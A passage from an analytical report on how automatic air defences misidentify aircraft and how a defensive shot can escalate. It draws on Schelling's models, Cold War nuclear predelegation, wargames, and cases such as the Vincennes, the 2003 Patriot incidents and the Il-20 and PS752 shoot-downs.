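Even the number of threats engaged, the simple part of the calculation, is uncertain. According to Cicurel and colleagues, General Caine said in April that American and Gulf forces had intercepted 1,700 ballistic missiles. The Jerusalem Post reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, later put the figure at 1,500 missiles across the region, along with more than 6,000 drones. Cooper's drone total is higher than the 5,156 that Cicurel and colleagues believe Iran had launched by 10 April. His count may cover a longer period or include drones from militias in Iraq.

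Governments also count different things. Reuters reported that by 3 March the United Arab Emirates had detected 186 ballistic missiles and intercepted 172, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed on its territory. The defence stopped 92 per cent of the missiles it needed to stop if those 13 were failed interceptions, or 99 per cent if it correctly ignored them. CSIS found it unclear whether the Gulf states' totals include interceptions by American forces, so adding the American and Gulf figures could count some missiles twice.

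Associated Press' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) puts interceptor use at about 1,500 missiles, but crews may fire more than one at the same target, so this total can't be used as a count of engagements.

### Mistakes that never reach the count

The total number of mistaken firings is unknown because some records are secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report. One briefing to the board was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys in a war with 11 officially reported US engagements. The extra volleys may have been second shots at the same missile or shots by allied batteries, but they may also have been shots at phantom tracks that hit nobody.

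Shots that miss and shots that a crew calls off are even more likely to be missing from the public record. A list of lost aircraft would include only one of the three friendly jets that *Gettysburg* targeted, and the Navy might never have published the other two cases if the first missile had also missed. In civil aviation, near misses are a main source of evidence about how accidents happen. If *Gettysburg* is typical, air defence has more near misses than accidents, but the public learns of them mostly when an investigation into a loss mentions them.

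The public figures also rarely include the weapon's mode. We cannot calculate separate error rates for automatic and semi-automatic fire without knowing how many of the nine correct engagements in 2003 took place in each mode, and how many friendly aircraft passed batteries in each. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the F-15Es, they do not belong in a count of shoot-downs by automatic defences.

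Most cases also have causes in both the machine and the crew. A rate based on two cases would change by half depending on whether the Tornado was classed as "machine error" or "human error". A broken transponder endangers one jet, but the IFF and data-link problems on *Gettysburg* endangered every friendly aircraft approaching the ship that night. The chance f can therefore be close to zero for months and then high for an hour, and an average over a whole war understates the danger in that hour.

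If identification is no better than it was in 2003, a planner could reasonably start by assuming the loss of one friendly aircraft for every 10,000 to 20,000 flights near the batteries, and should allow for a true rate several times higher or lower. A better estimate would need a count of the friendly aircraft that crews tracked, questioned and correctly left alone. The inquiry into Flight 655 published part of such a count for the Gulf in 1988, reporting 150 radio challenges in a month.

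## How a defensive shot can start an exchange of fire

Most aircraft that air defences have hit by mistake in recent wars belonged to the shooter's own side or to an ally, and nobody fired back. Along a tense border, the same mistake would hit a rival's aircraft. The rival's batteries may also have standing authority to fire, and its government may not believe the shot was an error.

The evidence on what would follow a defensive shot is much thinner than the evidence on mistaken firings. It consists of one well-documented incident in Iraq, a few wargames, and a body of theory that mostly dates from the Cold War.

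### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side sees as crossing an important line. It can be vertical, meaning more violent, or horizontal, meaning spread to new places or new kinds of target. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) distinguishes deliberate escalation from three unintended kinds: inadvertent, accidental and catalytic. Catalytic escalation happens when a third party's act sets two rivals against each other, for example a cyberattack that the victim blames on its main enemy. The other kinds matter most for air defence.

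| Kind | What happens | Example in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A government knowingly crosses a line to gain something, send a signal or avoid defeat | It orders strikes on the batteries that shot down its jet |
| Inadvertent | One side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation | It moves batteries to the border and switches on automatic mode for protection, and its neighbour sees preparations for an attack |
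| Accidental | An event that nobody intended widens the conflict | A battery mistakes a patrol aircraft for a missile |

Johnson warns that real crises mix these kinds of escalation. A battery could shoot down a jet by accident, the jet's government could deliberately bomb the battery, and the bombs could also destroy a radar that the battery's side needs to detect a nuclear attack. The distinction still matters for prevention, because better identification reduces accidents but doesn't help when a weapon works as its commander intended and alarms neighbouring states. To prevent that, the commander has to consider what those states can see.

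### From one shot to the next

The other side is likely to fire back if it misreads the first shot. The government that fired may learn within minutes that its crew or computer made a mistake, but the other government sees only a destroyed aircraft. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that errors by automated weapons are dangerous because an adversary may mistake a malfunction for an attack. A launch can be ambiguous even before the missile hits anything. American destroyers fire interceptors and land-attack cruise missiles from the same type of launch cell, so a flash on deck does not show which kind was launched.

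An automatic reply removes the chance to reconsider. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and called it off less than an hour before it was due. He had time to weigh the loss of an uncrewed aircraft against the number of people the strike might kill. A battery set to return fire cannot make that comparison. Scharre adds that a fault in one autonomous weapon may exist in all others of its type. A misleading signal could therefore set off several at once, whereas human crews would probably disagree about what they were seeing.

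Fast exchanges also leave no time to contact higher command. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 had heard nothing from its command for two days when American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. According to Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), its officers feared that war had begun and had authority to fire nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he did not think the Americans were attacking. Accounts of what was said on board come largely from the crew's later memories. But as in some of the mistaken shoot-downs, the crew had advance permission to fire, received a frightening signal and could not consult their superiors.

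Finally, both sides may feel pressure to fire first. This is the step that theorists have studied most closely.

### Schelling's householder and burglar

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might be about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

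Schelling, an economist, wanted to know whether such fears really feed on each other. In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and an attack by both at once is worth 0. Each side knows the chance P that the other will attack against its own interest, through irrationality or by accident. Holding back is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding back is better as long as

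P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, each side holds back unless it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. Below that limit, each side's fear of the other's fear does not add to the danger, but above it both attack at once. Two calculating players who know each other's P therefore never move gradually towards war.

Two sides can drift into an exchange of fire if fear makes each more likely to fire by mistake. A frightened householder may fire because his hand shakes. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treats a warning system as the military equivalent. A commander who thinks an attack more likely will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which brings more false alarms. This puts the other side in greater danger, so it lowers its own standard of evidence. Each side's reaction can be measured as the rise in its chance of firing by mistake per unit rise in the other's.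 The process settles down only if the product of the two reactions is less than 1.

Suppose that whenever one side's risk of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point. The product of the two responses is 0.25, and an initial rise of one point on one side ends as 1.33 points there and 0.67 on the other. If each side's risk instead rises by 1.2 points for every point on the other side, the product is 1.44 and both risks keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

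Schelling was modelling an all-out surprise attack, in which the first blow might decide the war. Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun brings no such advantage, so the model has little relevance to Phalanx. It fits a duel between a missile battery and a jet carrying anti-radiation missiles much better, because whichever fires first is likely to survive.

The theory's remedy is for both sides to become a little less ready to shoot. Schelling's example is two armed watchmen who patrol the same building in the dark, each tempted to fire at any figure he meets. Both would be safer if they agreed to hesitate and could enforce the agreement. Enforcement is difficult between states because neither side can see how much evidence the other's crews or computers require before firing. A satellite photograph of a launcher, for example, does not show whether it is in automatic mode.

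### The F-16 and the Patriot, 24 March 2003

American forces in Iraq came close to the watchmen's predicament the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. About 30 miles south of Najaf, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar and injured no one, according to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. No public account establishes whether the battery would have fired.

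Whether this was a case of reciprocal fear depends on what the pilot knew. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. The Air Force also maintained that the pilot did not know it was a Patriot, according to Trench Art, a military news site that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. If so, the pilot simply attacked what looked like an enemy.

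Other pilots had begun to see the Patriots as a threat. One F-16 pilot complained that the batteries kept locking on to American jets, and said of the damaged radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." In Schelling's terms, such a pilot puts a high value, h, on shooting first, because destroying a radar without casualties is almost as good as never meeting it. If h is 0.95, a 5 per cent chance that the battery will fire is enough to justify attacking it.

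The battery's side of the story is less well documented. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. The other accounts do not mention this, and the mortar fire may be a garbled account of the strike itself. According to The Register's *Patriot missile*, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the Patriots, said that everyone mistook the American missile for a mortar attack when it landed. Riggs also described screens full of ballistic missiles that did not exist, and a manufacturer's technician who burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

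Central Command's spokesman said that "all parties involved executed according to their training." If he was right, the crew and the pilot each acted as they had been trained, and the result was an attack on an American unit.

Most of these encounters ended without a shot. Pilots whom a Patriot had locked on to released chaff, turned hard, and radioed an early-warning aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. Opposing forces seldom have an intermediary like this who can speak to both sides. The F-16's missile also drew no return fire. It had disabled the radar that was tracking the jet, and the crews of other batteries had no reason to think American aircraft were hostile. If the batteries had belonged to an enemy, the crews nearby would have had every reason to treat the jet as hostile.

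### When the reply threatens nuclear forces

A government that loses a jet to a missile battery may decide to destroy the battery. It will probably attack the neighbouring batteries too, because its aircraft would have to pass them to reach the first. Such a strike can threaten far more than the attacker intends.

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a study of NATO's northern flank, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. NATO navies hunting Soviet attack submarines off northern Norway would also have endangered the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Moscow could not have known whether this was deliberate, and if it thought it was about to lose its nuclear forces, it would have had a reason to use them. The argument, which Posen developed in the book *Inadvertent Escalation*, also applies to air defences.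 Their radars may help to warn of bombers or guard a missile base, so an attack meant to punish one battery could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

Johnson examines how AI affects Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. For instance, a long-range battery on a border can protect a city and can also cover an invasion. The second is the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of combat, which Johnson expects to worsen as decisions speed up. The third is a military doctrine that favours attack. The argument is plausible but conceptual, with little evidence from cases, and it is mainly about weapons that could find and hit nuclear forces. Johnson's later article, *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, works through fictional scenarios.

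Recent events give the theory mixed support. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear a nuclear first strike from it. Russia would find it much harder to interpret a similar US attack calmly. SIPRI considers inadvertent escalation in Northern Europe, the region Posen wrote about, a neglected risk that is arguably more likely than a planned Russian attack on NATO.

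### A toy model of a chain of shots

A simple calculation with made-up figures shows why the number of batteries matters. It does not estimate the risk on any real border.

Suppose that each shot is visible to n opposing batteries, and that each of them replies with chance q, independently of the others. A shot then prompts nq replies on average, each reply prompts nq more, and the expected total is

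1 + nq + (nq)² + … = 1 / (1 − nq)

as long as nq is below 1. Above 1 the sum has no limit, although any particular chain may still die out by luck.

| Batteries facing each shot (n) | Chance that each replies (q) | Average replies per shot (nq) | Average total shots | Chance that the chain never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | No limit | About 34% |
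| 12 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | No limit | About 40% |

The first shot draws no reply about 66 per cent of the time with four batteries, and 28 per cent of the time with twelve. Each battery is no more likely to reply in the larger group, but the average number of replies to each shot rises above one, so a chain of fire can sustain itself. Halving each battery's chance of replying brings the average back below one.

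When the two sides behave differently, the product of their average replies per shot determines whether the chain ends. If one side averages 1.2 replies to each shot and the other 0.5, the product is 0.6, which is below 1, so the chain ends. This is Schelling's condition in another form, and it means that one side can stop the exchange by its own restraint, without an agreement. The cautious side may lose some of its batteries by doing so.

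The model leaves out a great deal. Batteries run out of missiles and stop firing when hit, so real chains cannot continue for ever. The chance q also changes during the fighting, and may rise as crews become frightened or fall when headquarters orders them to hold fire. Scharre's point about shared faults undermines the assumption that batteries act independently. If twelve batteries run the same software, they may all ignore a shot or all reply to it. The average is still 1.2 replies, but usually no battery replies and occasionally all twelve do.

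The most uncertain number is q. An interceptor fired at an aircraft does not threaten the other side's batteries, and those batteries can reply only if they have a target. For purely defensive weapons, q is probably close to zero unless aircraft are within range or the system can also strike enemy launchers. A chain of return fire becomes plausible when interceptors, armed jets and weapons for destroying radars are all present, as they were over Iraq.

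### The stock-market comparison

Writers on this subject often call a runaway exchange between machines a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within minutes.

The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the event in a joint 2010 report. A large investor's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the share market. High-frequency trading programs bought some and quickly sold them on, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price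 began to climb.

Individual shares went on falling for several minutes after the pause, and some traded at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

*Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, draws on this history to propose circuit breakers for the battlefield. Treaties would require every side's AI systems to pause or reduce offensive action if an agreed measure of escalation rose too quickly. Sensors would keep running during the pause. The measure might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is that a financial exchange can halt all its traders, but nobody can halt two armies. An attacker could also deliberately stay just below the limit.

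An exchange of fire between air-defence batteries would usually unfold more slowly than automated trading, because a trade takes thousandths of a second and weapons have to fly. An interceptor travelling at 1 km a second needs half a minute to cover 30 km, and any reply takes about as long again. In the toy model with twelve batteries, ten rounds of replies at 30 seconds each would take five minutes and produce about 32 shots on average. Five minutes is little time for a government to act, but a battalion commander could order a halt if the radios work. At close range the exchange would be much quicker.

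In the 2010 flash crash, a few seconds of calm were enough to bring buyers back because the price was obviously too low. A pause in shooting does not give the two sides a similar reason to make peace, especially the side that has lost more. Deaths also cannot be reversed in the way that a financial exchange can cancel trades.

The comparison still holds in one respect. Each side could limit its own weapons, so that a battery stops after a few automatic shots at unconfirmed targets and waits for a person. This needs no treaty and, judging by the toy model, may be enough if it lowers one side's average far enough. Like any limit on engagements, it could let real threats through in a saturation attack, but exempting confirmed ballistic missiles would reduce that risk.

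### What wargames have found

The best-known experiment is a single wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future crisis in East Asia, with China opposing the United States and its allies. Players directed crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces and could choose how independently the machines acted.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. Crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because putting lives at risk shows commitment, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker promise to defend an ally. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side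 wants to de-escalate.

Using the settings as a signal looks especially risky. The other side cannot see a setting unless somebody announces it, and a commander who switches to automatic to look determined also gives up control over the next shot. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute that examined the game, concludes more broadly that people will have to deter machines and machines will have to deter one another. A battery in automatic mode is hard to deter because it fires when a track meets its conditions, and threats or apologies have no effect until a person changes the setting.

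RAND calls the work exploratory, which is fair because one game cannot show how often escalation would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated with ordinary weapons. Players also know that nobody will die, and those who join a game about autonomous weapons may expect the weapons to cause trouble.

Newer war games have more players but were designed to answer different questions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models given the same task. The people and the models broadly agreed but differed in the particular actions they chose. This is useful evidence about software that advises commanders, but not much about a gun that follows a fixed rule.

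*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is an article by a journalist who played a Chinese general in a wargame run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the game, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US soldiers. American politicians and media then called for revenge, and the United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan. The malfunction and the public reaction were scripted, so the game can show what players do after such an accident but not how likely the accident or the reaction is.

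The most sceptical result comes from the exercises in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, where not knowing what the other side's algorithms could do raised the risk of escalation only once fighting had begun below the nuclear level. If that holds outside the exercises, automatic weapons are less likely to start a war between calm rivals than to make a small clash harder to contain.

### The case against the fear

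Pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it believes another is about to attack, have been rare, which supports the sceptics. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders who fear an attack usually wait, partly because whoever strikes first looks like the aggressor and loses support at home and abroad.

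Reiter's evidence is reassuring about the last step, from a clash to a war, because a government still has to choose to go on fighting. It is less reassuring about the earlier steps, because the political consequences of shooting first restrain a president but have no effect on a battery in automatic mode. Reiter's list also has only three wars, one of them very large, and leaves out clashes that fell short of war.

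A second objection is that Phalanx and Iron Dome destroy missiles, shells and rockets, which the attacker expected to lose, so it has no deaths to avenge. A good defence can even calm a crisis, since a government whose people are unhurt is under less pressure to retaliate. Losing a drone also seems to provoke less than losing a crewed aircraft. The Forge describes wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which military officers retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone.

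The Forge disputes the comforting conclusion with a counter-example from 10 February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had flown into its airspace from Syria. Israel then bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange went on until Russia stepped in.

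This is a real chain of escalation that began with a correct defensive shot. It is weak evidence against Lin-Greenberg's argument, however, because the sharpest jump came after the loss of a crewed jet, as he would predict. It is also weak evidence of a flash war, because governments ordered the main strikes and had time to consider them, and an outside power had time to intervene. The Forge argues that uncrewed aircraft helped to start the trouble by making Iran willing to take a risk it would not have taken with a pilot on board. That effect would exist even if every air defence in the region needed a human order to fire.

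The sceptics' case is strongest for short-range guns and rocket interceptors. It is much weaker for long-range batteries, which can kill an aircrew and whose interceptors can come down in the wrong country. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village. Polish investigators traced it to Ukraine's air defences, which had presumably fired it at a Russian missile. The case is weaker still if someone links a battery to weapons that fire back at the launch site, because a false alarm would then send a missile into the other side's territory without anyone ordering it.

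Leys goes further than the sceptics and argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could help to prevent unintended escalation in a crisis. A machine does not panic as a frightened crew might, and an uncrewed vessel can take a first hit without anyone dying, so its owner can program it to hold fire. But the same reasoning counts against the American policy change of 2023, which made it easier to give uncrewed vessels automatic self-defence weapons.

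## What governments did after mistaken shoot-downs

In every widely known case since 1962, the government that lost an aircraft to a mistaken or unauthorised shot did not go to war over it. Most of these governments had hours or days to decide how to respond, and many had lost the aircraft to a friendly force. The cases that came closest to testing standing authority to fire between armed rivals date from the Cold War, when the United States allowed its air-defence officers to fire nuclear weapons without asking the president.

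### Advance approval for nuclear air defence

Until the mid-1950s, any use of a nuclear weapon needed the president's explicit permission. In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of MIT, told Eisenhower that this rule would not work against Soviet bombers, because once radar detected a raid there would be too little time to reach the president and still destroy the bombers far from their targets. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence, with "advance authority" for their instant use. A nuclear blast would make up for the poor aim of existing missiles, and the panel thought it would do little harm on the ground if it went off high enough.

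Eisenhower approved the idea on 18 April 1956, though the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gives the date as 19 April. In January 1957 the Air Force put into service the Genie, a nuclear rocket for interceptor jets to fire at bombers. The Army's nuclear Nike-Hercules missile followed. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

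The arrangement was meant to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, described it to a magazine in 1957. He said the president had approved the use of any weapon "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system", and that officers would probably be on the phone to Washington "when the thing went off". That condition is loose for a nuclear weapon, because someone has to decide which aircraft are hostile.

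In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for a wider authorisation that covered other nuclear weapons in an emergency, such as an attack that cut communications with the president (National Security Archive). A draft in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb) ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. An officer would have had to judge how to apply these limits during an attack.

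### Florida and Alaska, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States now had to worry about bombers from the south, so General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, sent a Nike-Hercules battalion to the Miami area. The rules for Florida allowed only high-explosive warheads. Gerhart asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, whether this cancelled his existing authority. He pointed out that most Nike-Hercules units had no high-explosive warheads.

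The Chiefs replied that defences around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless events elsewhere showed that a wider attack had begun. The next day a general in their war room asked whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. He was mostly right, as each of 34 sites had only two high-explosive warheads. The Florida battalion could obey the order because all 72 of its missiles carried high explosive, but most batteries elsewhere could not have obeyed a similar order for long. Senior officials had restricted the use of nuclear weapons without knowing how few of their weapons were non-nuclear.

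The Florida restriction did not cover Alaska. Earlier that week, when forces there went on higher alert, the F-102 interceptors at Galena had switched from conventional to nuclear missiles, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby, flying a U-2 spy plane to collect air samples near the North Pole, lost his way and entered Soviet airspace. Another U-2, flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, was over Cuba that morning.

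| Washington time, 27 October | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:20 | Soviet missiles destroy Anderson's U-2 over Cuba |
| 11:56 | Soviet fighters take off to intercept Maultsby |
| 12:29 | More Soviet fighters take off from another base |
| 13:41 | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learns that Maultsby is missing |
| 13:45 | McNamara tells President Kennedy |
| 14:03 | An officer tells the Joint Chiefs that Anderson is 30 to 40 minutes overdue |
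| 14:25 | Maultsby lands in Alaska |
| After 16:00 | Kennedy's advisers hear that Anderson is dead |

Two of the nuclear-armed F-102s took off to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet fighters away from him. If a Soviet fighter had followed him over Alaska, it might well have counted as hostile in the system. The American and Soviet fighters never met. The Air Force had tracked the whole flight by listening to Soviet radio traffic, but according to the National Security Archive (2008), McNamara did not hear about it until more than an hour and a half after Maultsby crossed the border. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, which might have pushed them to "a fateful step".

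Commanders had armed the jets with nuclear weapons for use against bombers. The same jets were on duty when a lost pilot needed help, so they carried those weapons on the rescue mission without anyone having decided that they should.

Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked for a new order to prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. An aide reported that the Joint Chiefs objected because "it compromises their standing instructions", according to a transcript on History News Network. The Chiefs also insisted that existing orders already required the president's permission.

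### The U-2 over Cuba

The Soviet officers who killed Anderson knew that they were firing at an American spy plane, so their mistake was not misidentification. According to a retired US colonel's account in Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), the general in charge of Soviet air defences on the island had put his radars into full combat mode the night before and watched Anderson fly over a cruise missile battery. When he could not reach Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, he ordered the shot himself.

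The Soviet government had not wanted the shoot-down. The next day the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", since an agreement was emerging (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). Another order that evening grounded Soviet fighters to avoid encounters with American reconnaissance planes, and referred to an earlier order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles (Malinovsky). The government had been stricter about nuclear weapons. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet nuclear arrangements, says the ministry considered letting Pliyev use short-range nuclear missiles if an invasion cut his communications. He never had that authority during the crisis, and on 27 October Malinovsky repeated that he could not use any nuclear weapon without orders.

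Officials in Washington knew none of this when they had to decide how to respond. Four days earlier Kennedy had approved a plan for responding to the loss of a U-2, set out in the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If the evidence pointed to hostile action, his advisers expected to recommend an immediate strike on the missile site most likely to have fired. McNamara could order the strike himself, but only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was "very clear".

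The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urging an attack on the site the next day. Kennedy put off the decision until he knew whether the firing would continue and how Moscow would answer his latest offer. The library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that by nine that evening he had decided the United States should destroy the missile sites if the defences fired on American planes again the next day and the results of the UN's talks with Moscow were known. The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles.

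The Joint Chiefs did not push for the single strike either. In the U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, typed from handwritten notes made in 1976, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force says that it would invite retaliation and that "We have little to gain and a lot to lose". General Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles. Both men instead wanted a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday, 29 October. Their objections show a weakness in retaliation plans written in advance. An immediate strike had looked sensible on 23 October. By the 27th the missiles in Cuba were on their launchers, but a battery with standing authority to return fire would still have carried out the old plan.

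### Six shoot-downs compared

| Aircraft | Relations at the time | Who fired | What the government that lost people believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American U-2, Cuba, 1962 | Rivals in a crisis | Soviet officers, without Moscow's order | A hostile act | Put off a strike |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The US and Iran were exchanging fire at sea | A US captain | A deliberate attack | Went to the UN and to court |
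| Russian Il-20, Syria, 2018 | Allies | A Syrian missile crew | Israel had caused it | Sent S-300 missiles to Syria |
| Indian Mi-17, 2019 | Same air force, during a clash with Pakistan | An Indian missile crew | At first, an accident; later, its own mistake | Disciplined officers |
| Flight PS752, Iran, 2020 | Ukraine and Iran were at peace | An Iranian operator, against orders | A crime, possibly not one man's | Sought trials, compensation and a court ruling |
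| Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, 2024 | Friendly | A Russian air-defence unit | A mistake that Moscow was hiding | Cut ties, then settled |

Iran had strong reasons to think that the *Vincennes* had fired on Flight 655 deliberately. American ships had sunk or crippled several Iranian vessels in April 1988, and Washington openly favoured Iraq, which had been at war with Iran since 1980. President Reagan expressed regret but called the shoot-down a proper defensive action. In 1990 the captain, Will Rogers, received a medal for his service commanding the ship, which many Iranians took as an insult.

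Iran did not attack American forces after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. It complained to the UN Security Council, which expressed distress but condemned nobody, and in 1989 it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

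The shoot-down may have helped to end the Iran–Iraq war. Iran accepted a ceasefire about two weeks later, and some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the fighting. Iran had also lost a series of battles that spring and was running out of money, so it is unclear how much the shoot-down mattered. If it did matter, Iran moved towards peace partly because it misread an accident, and a state that thought it could win might have kept fighting instead.

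Whether a government believes an attack was an accident also depends on who carried it out. After an Iraqi jet attacked the USS *Stark* in 1987, Washington did not want a quarrel with Iraq and accepted its apology within days, although the pilot had fired two missiles.

### When Russia blamed a third country

On 17 September 2018 Israeli jets struck targets near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syrian crews fired S-200 missiles, a long-range type from the 1960s, and one hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft coming in to land at a nearby base, killing all 15 people on board.

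Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel, saying that Israeli pilots had used the larger Russian aircraft as cover and that Israel had given less than a minute's warning over the two countries' military hotline. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired, and sent the head of its air force to Moscow with its data. President Putin at first spoke of a chain of tragic accidents, but a week after the loss Russia announced that it would give Syria the S-300, a more modern air-defence system whose delivery it had put off for years at Israel's request.

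Russia's remedy is better evidence of what caused the accident than its accusation against Israel. Russia promised Syria S-300s and equipment that would let Syrian command posts recognise Russian aircraft. If the Syrians needed this equipment, they had been firing long-range missiles around a Russian base without a reliable way to identify Russian planes. Israel's short warning may have made the accident more likely, but it cannot explain why a Syrian battery fired at a plane that its ally flew every day.

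Neither Russia nor Syria had any interest in fighting the other, so the consequences of the mistake fell on Israel, which had not fired the missile. Syria's mistake damaged relations between Russia and Israel, which had been cooperating. This was a mild form of what Johnson calls catalytic escalation. The damage was limited, since Israel went on bombing targets in Syria and Russia did not use its own air defences to stop it.

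### India's own missile

On 27 February 2019, the day after India bombed a target inside Pakistan, Indian and Pakistani jets fought over Kashmir. During the fighting an Indian air-defence missile shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. Officials at first described it as a crash. That October the new head of the air force, Rakesh Bhadauria, admitted that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter and called it a big mistake. The air force's inquiry blamed air force personnel for failures in identification and in communication between the base and the crew.

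India had no one to retaliate against for the crash, but the timing was dangerous. Both countries have nuclear weapons, each had just bombed targets across the border or the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan was holding an Indian pilot. If India had believed in the first hours that a Pakistani missile had killed the seven people near Srinagar, it would have been under heavy pressure to strike again. Pakistan denied involvement, and India did not accuse it. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March.

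### Two airliners and two kinds of denial

Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight PS752, then admitted it on 11 January 2020, after Canada and other governments had said their intelligence pointed to a missile. The denial brought protesters into the streets of Tehran and convinced many of the victims' families that the state was protecting senior officers. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people and gave the commander of the missile unit the longest term. The families' associations rejected the trial. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023. None of these countries threatened force, and Ukraine had neither the means to use it against Iran nor a reason to want a war.

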